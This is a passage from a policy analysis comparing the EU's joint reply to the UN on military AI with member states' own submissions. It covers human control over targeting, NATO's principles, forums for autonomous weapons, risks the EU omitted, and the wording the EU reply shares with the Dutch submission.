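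The EU's military advisers have been more specific about targeting, but their advice is not binding. The EU Military Committee, which brings together the member states' chiefs of defence, agreed its position five weeks after the EU's reply. In the European External Action Service's *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025), the committee wrote that AI "can support but not replace human judgment in targeting". It called human validation essential, especially for estimates of collateral damage (the harm an attack may do to civilians and their property), which the officer has no time to check.

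The committee also warned that banning military AI too early could stop EU forces from developing defences against Russia or China. It wanted a full legal, strategic and operational assessment before any restriction. Yet it proposed that the EU and NATO promote a dedicated forum to define norms, which is more than the EU had requested at the UN. The committee's more detailed advice remains secret because the published version omits some passages and the whole technical annex.

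The European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military capabilities together, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. The paper is also only guidance. The Military Committee wants the agency to support common EU standards that match NATO's. If defence ministries write such standards into contracts, suppliers would have to meet them even though the AI Act does not apply.

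Austria told the UN in A/80/78 that the Act does not apply to military AI, but that its risk-based approach "might prove useful" for the wide range of military applications. An army could, for instance, have few rules for software that schedules repairs, strict rules for software that recommends targets, and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

The idea is sensible, but the Act's categories would not transfer directly. They are based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while many weapons are meant to injure or kill. A military version would need to be based on other risks, such as unlawful attacks or accidental escalation. The hardest part would be getting governments to agree on which uses belong in which category.

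### AI that moves between civilian and military use

Whereas the AI Act excludes military uses, the General Assembly stated in the preamble of resolution 79/239 that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Neither text deals fully with dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, but the problem differs depending on whether the technology moves from civilian to military use or the reverse.

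The AI Act, a binding law, covers a military system once it enters civilian use, though possibly too late for anyone to examine how its developers built it. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian product. That use is instead part of a UN discussion that has so far produced no binding rules on military AI. The Act therefore does not require anyone to check whether a product that was safe enough for an office is also safe enough to help select targets.

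In paragraph 61 of his report, the Secretary-General called the potential integration of civilian AI into the military domain "a growing cause for concern" because AI is easy to repurpose, which makes oversight and accountability harder. He urged states to examine the "blurring of lines" between civilian and military uses, but did not propose a rule for products that move between them.

The EU Military Committee raised a similar concern, noting that civilian technology companies are driving the development of generative AI, which leaves an important military technology largely outside government control. It recommended clear boundaries between civilian and military applications where possible, and wanted export controls to define categories of dual-use AI. Export controls could limit who obtains the technology, but they would not regulate how a European army uses a product bought domestically.

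## How EU member states' own submissions compare

At least eleven EU members also sent the UN replies in their own names. Nine of these replies are in the annex to A/80/78. The Republic of Bulgaria's *Submission of a reply to resolution 79/239* and the reply of the Republic of Poland (2025) are only in the online library of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, along with late replies. Bulgaria's reply is undated, but Poland's is dated 26 March 2025, more than two weeks before the deadline, so either Poland sent it late or the UN overlooked it.

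The other sixteen members apparently relied on the joint reply, though not necessarily out of indifference. Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Luxembourg and Portugal have no reply in the annex, but the United Nations lists all five among the 22 initial sponsors of the draft resolution.

France and Spain wrote in their own languages, so quotations from their replies are UN translations, and small differences in wording mean little.

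### How much human control

The EU wrote that humans must "always" retain judgement and control over the use of force. In its *National contribution to SG report* (2025), the Kingdom of the Netherlands agreed that humans must retain control, but argued that more human control "does not ensure more responsible AI". It said the right degree of human control can range from direct control to high levels of autonomy, and that states should decide it case by case, depending on the operational context, the system's parameters and how people interact with it.

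There is a good argument for the Dutch case-by-case approach. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may protect a ship's crew better if nobody has to approve each shot. But the approach sets no minimum level of control, and the armed force that wants to use a system will often be the one judging how much control it needs. The Dutch view is compatible with the EU's, because the EU required that there "always" be control but did not say how much.

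Germany proposed a "framework of human control", a set of steps that fix clear boundaries within which an algorithm may operate. It considers such a framework necessary for any weapon to comply with international humanitarian law, and wants control to include "an element of judgment" as well as technical means. In the example of the officer with 90 seconds per target, the boundaries might restrict the software to a certain area or certain kinds of target. This would help her if it shortened the list enough, but Germany did not say how tight the boundaries should be.

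Of the member states' submissions in A/80/78, France's came closest to addressing the problem of an operator who has 90 seconds to check a system's output. It said operators and commanders must be able to use their own judgement to check whether a system's results comply with their orders and with the law, which the operator cannot do in that time. But France also described the task as finding appropriate human control "without restricting the capabilities" of the system, which counts against slowing the software down to give the operator more time. France called the issue complex and did not say which consideration should prevail. It also wanted armed forces to formalise who is responsible for command, control and execution, which would help settle whether the operator or the commander is to blame for a mistake.

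Spain ruled out "delegating final decisions to machines", but elsewhere in its reply it set a weaker requirement, that critical decisions should not be delegated "exclusively" to AI. The officer's hurried approval would satisfy both, since she makes the final decision. Bulgaria wanted human control and judgement at "every stage" of using military AI with serious consequences. That could include the stage when the software selects candidates and discards the rest, which the other governments did not clearly cover.

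The submissions from Finland, Lithuania (2025) and Poland do not mention human control over the use of force. The EU's joint submission is firmer on this point than some members' own.

### Rules and military advantage

Finland and Lithuania seem to disagree about regulation. Finland called adopting "international principles or regulations" fundamental to ensuring compliance with international law and reducing the risk of conflict. Lithuania urged states to avoid "unnecessary excessive restrictions", especially if "irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". Poland warned against "over-regulation". Bulgaria called responsible AI essential for keeping a military edge over those who use the technology for malign purposes.

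Lithuania argues that a country that accepts limits its opponent ignores may lose a war it could have won. This is a serious objection to some new restrictions, particularly since nobody can easily inspect another army's software. It does not apply to existing humanitarian law, which binds an army even when its enemy breaks it. It is also a weak objection to limits that put an army at little disadvantage, such as a requirement to test a system before using it.

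The member states disagree less than they appear to. Finland wrote "principles or regulations", so non-binding principles might satisfy it, and Lithuania also supports norms and principles. Finland wanted to remain free to develop lawful defence capabilities, and said that a technological edge can make up for smaller numbers. Germany, France and the Netherlands also wanted to protect research or innovation.

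None of the eleven member states asked for a binding treaty on military AI as a whole. (Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, called in A/80/78 for "mandatory legal and ethical frameworks".) Member states therefore probably disagree about binding rules less than the EU's silence on them might suggest.

Three members described a set of principles that the EU did not mention. NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 as part of its AI strategy, which it revised in 2024. Lithuania listed them and stressed that they are not legally binding:

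- **Lawfulness:** armed forces develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** humans answer for what the system does.
- **Explainability and traceability:** the relevant personnel can understand the system and audit how it was made.
- **Reliability:** the system has well-defined uses, and its makers test it for them throughout its life.
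- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users try to minimise unintended bias.

Germany helped draft these principles, and its armed forces follow them for AI in weapon systems. Spain adopted a version with a seventh principle, privacy, and has distributed a NATO toolkit for applying the principles.

The EU may have left NATO out of its submission because Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are not members, but it could have adopted the content of NATO's principles without naming the alliance. Those principles give German and Spanish officers more specific guidance than the EU's submission does.

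### Autonomous weapons

The General Assembly had asked for a focus on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, and most members kept their remarks on these weapons short. Austria explicitly limited itself to restating that it wants a legally binding instrument. Italy said such an instrument should ban weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, regulate those that can, and take the form of a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

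A protocol would also bind the states that joined it, so Austria and Italy differ mainly over where to negotiate. Italy called the Convention "by far the most suitable forum". Austria also valued the Convention's talks in Geneva, but pointed to the General Assembly's consultations in New York as well. The choice matters because the Convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text, whereas the Assembly can vote.

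Member states also differed on timing. Germany wanted the Geneva group of experts to fulfil its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025", while France wanted it to be able to continue after 2026 under a new mandate. The Kingdom of the Netherlands, in a separate UN consultation on these weapons, emphasised the need to specify existing legal frameworks further.

The UN had been discussing these weapons since 2013, as Austria noted, but the Geneva group's task was still modest. Under the 2023 mandate that Italy cited, the group was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging whether it would be binding. Austria's binding instrument and Italy's protocol would both go further.

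### Where governments should discuss military AI

The EU did not name a preferred forum for military AI in general, while France made the most developed proposal of any EU member. France wanted a single dedicated process, open to all states and to companies, scientists and civil society, and suggested that the General Assembly's First Committee might be the right place. It argued that one framework would avoid duplicated effort. The Secretary-General later recommended something similar.

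France's process, however, would be cautious about new law and would prioritize respect for existing law, through guiding principles and exchanges of best practice. France considered it "absolutely essential" that states that develop and use these systems take part, and wanted rules of procedure that ensure consensus. This would make any outcome more credible with the major military powers, but it would also let any of them block it. That is a real risk, given that the United States and Russia opposed even informal talks in 2025.

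Germany saw less need for a new forum, writing that existing processes provide "an excellent framework", and promised to broaden support for REAIM and the Political Declaration. Greece, together with France and South Korea, had organised an informal meeting of Security Council members on AI a week before the deadline. Poland encouraged dialogue in "relevant international formats" without choosing one. These positions are hard to combine into one recommendation, which may be why the EU did not make one.

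### Risks that national governments added

The table lists subjects missing from the EU's reply that members raised in their own.

| Subject missing from the EU's reply | Members that raised it |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or algorithms | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Netherlands, Spain |
| Cyberattacks or cybersecurity | Austria, Finland, France, Greece, Lithuania, Netherlands, Spain |
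| Protection of civilians | Austria, Greece, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| Spread of chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction | Austria, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland |
| Disinformation | Austria, Finland, France, Greece, Netherlands |
| Testing | France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain |
| AI in nuclear command | Germany, Greece |

Greece called the use of AI in nuclear command and decision support "one of the most alarming challenges". It wanted human involvement in these decisions and protection against cyberattacks that might cause escalation. Germany warned of serious effects on strategic stability. It had hosted a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin in June 2024.

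France, the EU's only nuclear power, did not discuss nuclear command in its reply. Yet Japan recalled in A/80/78 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions. France could presumably have accepted a sentence in the joint reply that went no further than this promise.

Germany gave the most detail on biological weapons. It feared that AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could be combined with synthetic biology to design harmful proteins that escape detection. It also feared that someone could use human genome data to develop weapons against particular ethnic groups. Austria added that if AI makes expertise easy to obtain, weapons programmes can be smaller and so harder to detect. Both governments also expected AI to help with detection, for example by finding suspicious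 money flows or patterns in satellite data.

Poland said that the EU had already considered what AI means for weapons of mass destruction, and suggested that this work could be useful to the UN. The EU was therefore already familiar with the subject when it left it out of its own submission.

Several member states discussed disinformation and cyberattacks in conflicts that may never become open war. Finland wrote that hostile operations in peacetime can blur the boundary between war and peace, and that AI is already being used to influence elections. Austria wrote that the number and skill of human operators no longer limit how much false content a campaign can produce. Greece raised concerns about campaigns that turn local people against peacekeepers. The Kingdom of the Netherlands wrote that false information and automated attacks could contribute to escalation by eroding trust between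 countries already close to conflict. The EU also warned of escalation, but only through faster decisions and mistaken analyses.

Spain gave the most practical advice on testing. It said engineers should test a system in a different setting from the one in which they trained it, put it under heavy load and check how far it departs from permitted behaviour. It also said operators need a way to disconnect the system if it does something unplanned. France wanted lawyers to repeat their review of a weapon when new components significantly change its effects, which is useful for software that changes after an army buys it.

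The officer could learn from such tests how often her software mistakes a school for a barracks. The tests would not give her more time, but a commander who knew the error rate would find it harder to justify a pace of 40 targets an hour.

### The overlap with the Dutch text

The EU's passage on escalation is nearly identical to one that the Netherlands submitted four days earlier, on 7 April. The similarity is clearer in the original submissions than in the UN's edited versions. The Netherlands wrote that AI accelerates the "OODA loop" by increasing "speed and scale capabilities", and that misperceptions may then arise from discrepancies between "military intentions and the analyses produced by AI-driven systems". The EU used the same phrases in the same order, but wrote "inconsistencies" instead of "discrepancies". Both concluded that AI could unintentionally contribute to escalation.

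The Dutch and EU submissions also both contain the words "Humans must remain responsible and accountable" and a remark that nobody can yet foresee all the benefits and risks. Their opening sentences match too. The General Assembly had asked about "opportunities and challenges", but both submissions refer to "challenges and opportunities" and rearrange the rest of the phrase in the same way.

So much shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either one text was copied in part from the other, or both drew on a third. The overlap does not prove who wrote the passage first. The dates are only for the finished documents, and the EU probably had a draft before 7 April, since 27 governments needed time to agree on it. The Dutch could have taken sentences from that draft.

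A Dutch origin is still the more likely explanation. The Netherlands had begun the REAIM summits and had proposed the resolution with South Korea, so it had reason to have text ready. The title of the Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) shows how closely the country identified with the initiative. The Dutch passage is also fuller. It warns that AI can identify targets faster than humans and on a larger scale, which may make conflicts more intense and more lethal for combatants. The EU's version lacks this warning but adds that speed makes human control harder to retain.

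The most important difference concerns human control. The Dutch text calls for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, while the EU left out that qualifier and wrote "always". If the drafters worked from a Dutch text, someone chose to change this, perhaps because a member feared that "context-appropriate" would let armies reduce control whenever it was inconvenient. The drafters may instead have taken the phrase "human judgment and control over the use of force" from the resolution, which has no such qualifier. The EU accepted "context-appropriate" for autonomous weapons six months later, so any objection either did not last or did not extend to that debate.

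### A lowest common denominator or a shared base?

The joint reply may contain only what no government objected to. The passages on governance fit this reading. Members disagreed about a UN forum and about how much human control is enough, and the EU neither proposed a forum nor specified a level of control.

Hurried drafting, or a decision to keep the text short, explains the risks missing from the EU's joint reply better than disagreement among member states does. Nine of the eleven governments mentioned bias in their own submissions. The EU also stated that all its members had signed the Political Declaration, which, as Italy noted, commits signatories to minimising bias. A sentence on bias should therefore have been easy to agree on, as should one on testing or protecting civilians.

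The joint reply can also be read as a base for members to build on. The EU's rules allow members to add to a common position, and none of the eleven disputed the reply's two principles, compliance with international law and human control over force. Spain's tests and Germany's boundaries can both be understood as ways to apply those principles.

None of the member states' own replies cited or built on the EU submission, and four of the ten dated replies (Poland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Greece) were finished before it. They cited REAIM, the Political Declaration and, in some cases, NATO's principles instead. The replies do share common ground, but it consists mostly of commitments the governments had made elsewhere, and the EU submission repeats only a small part of those commitments.
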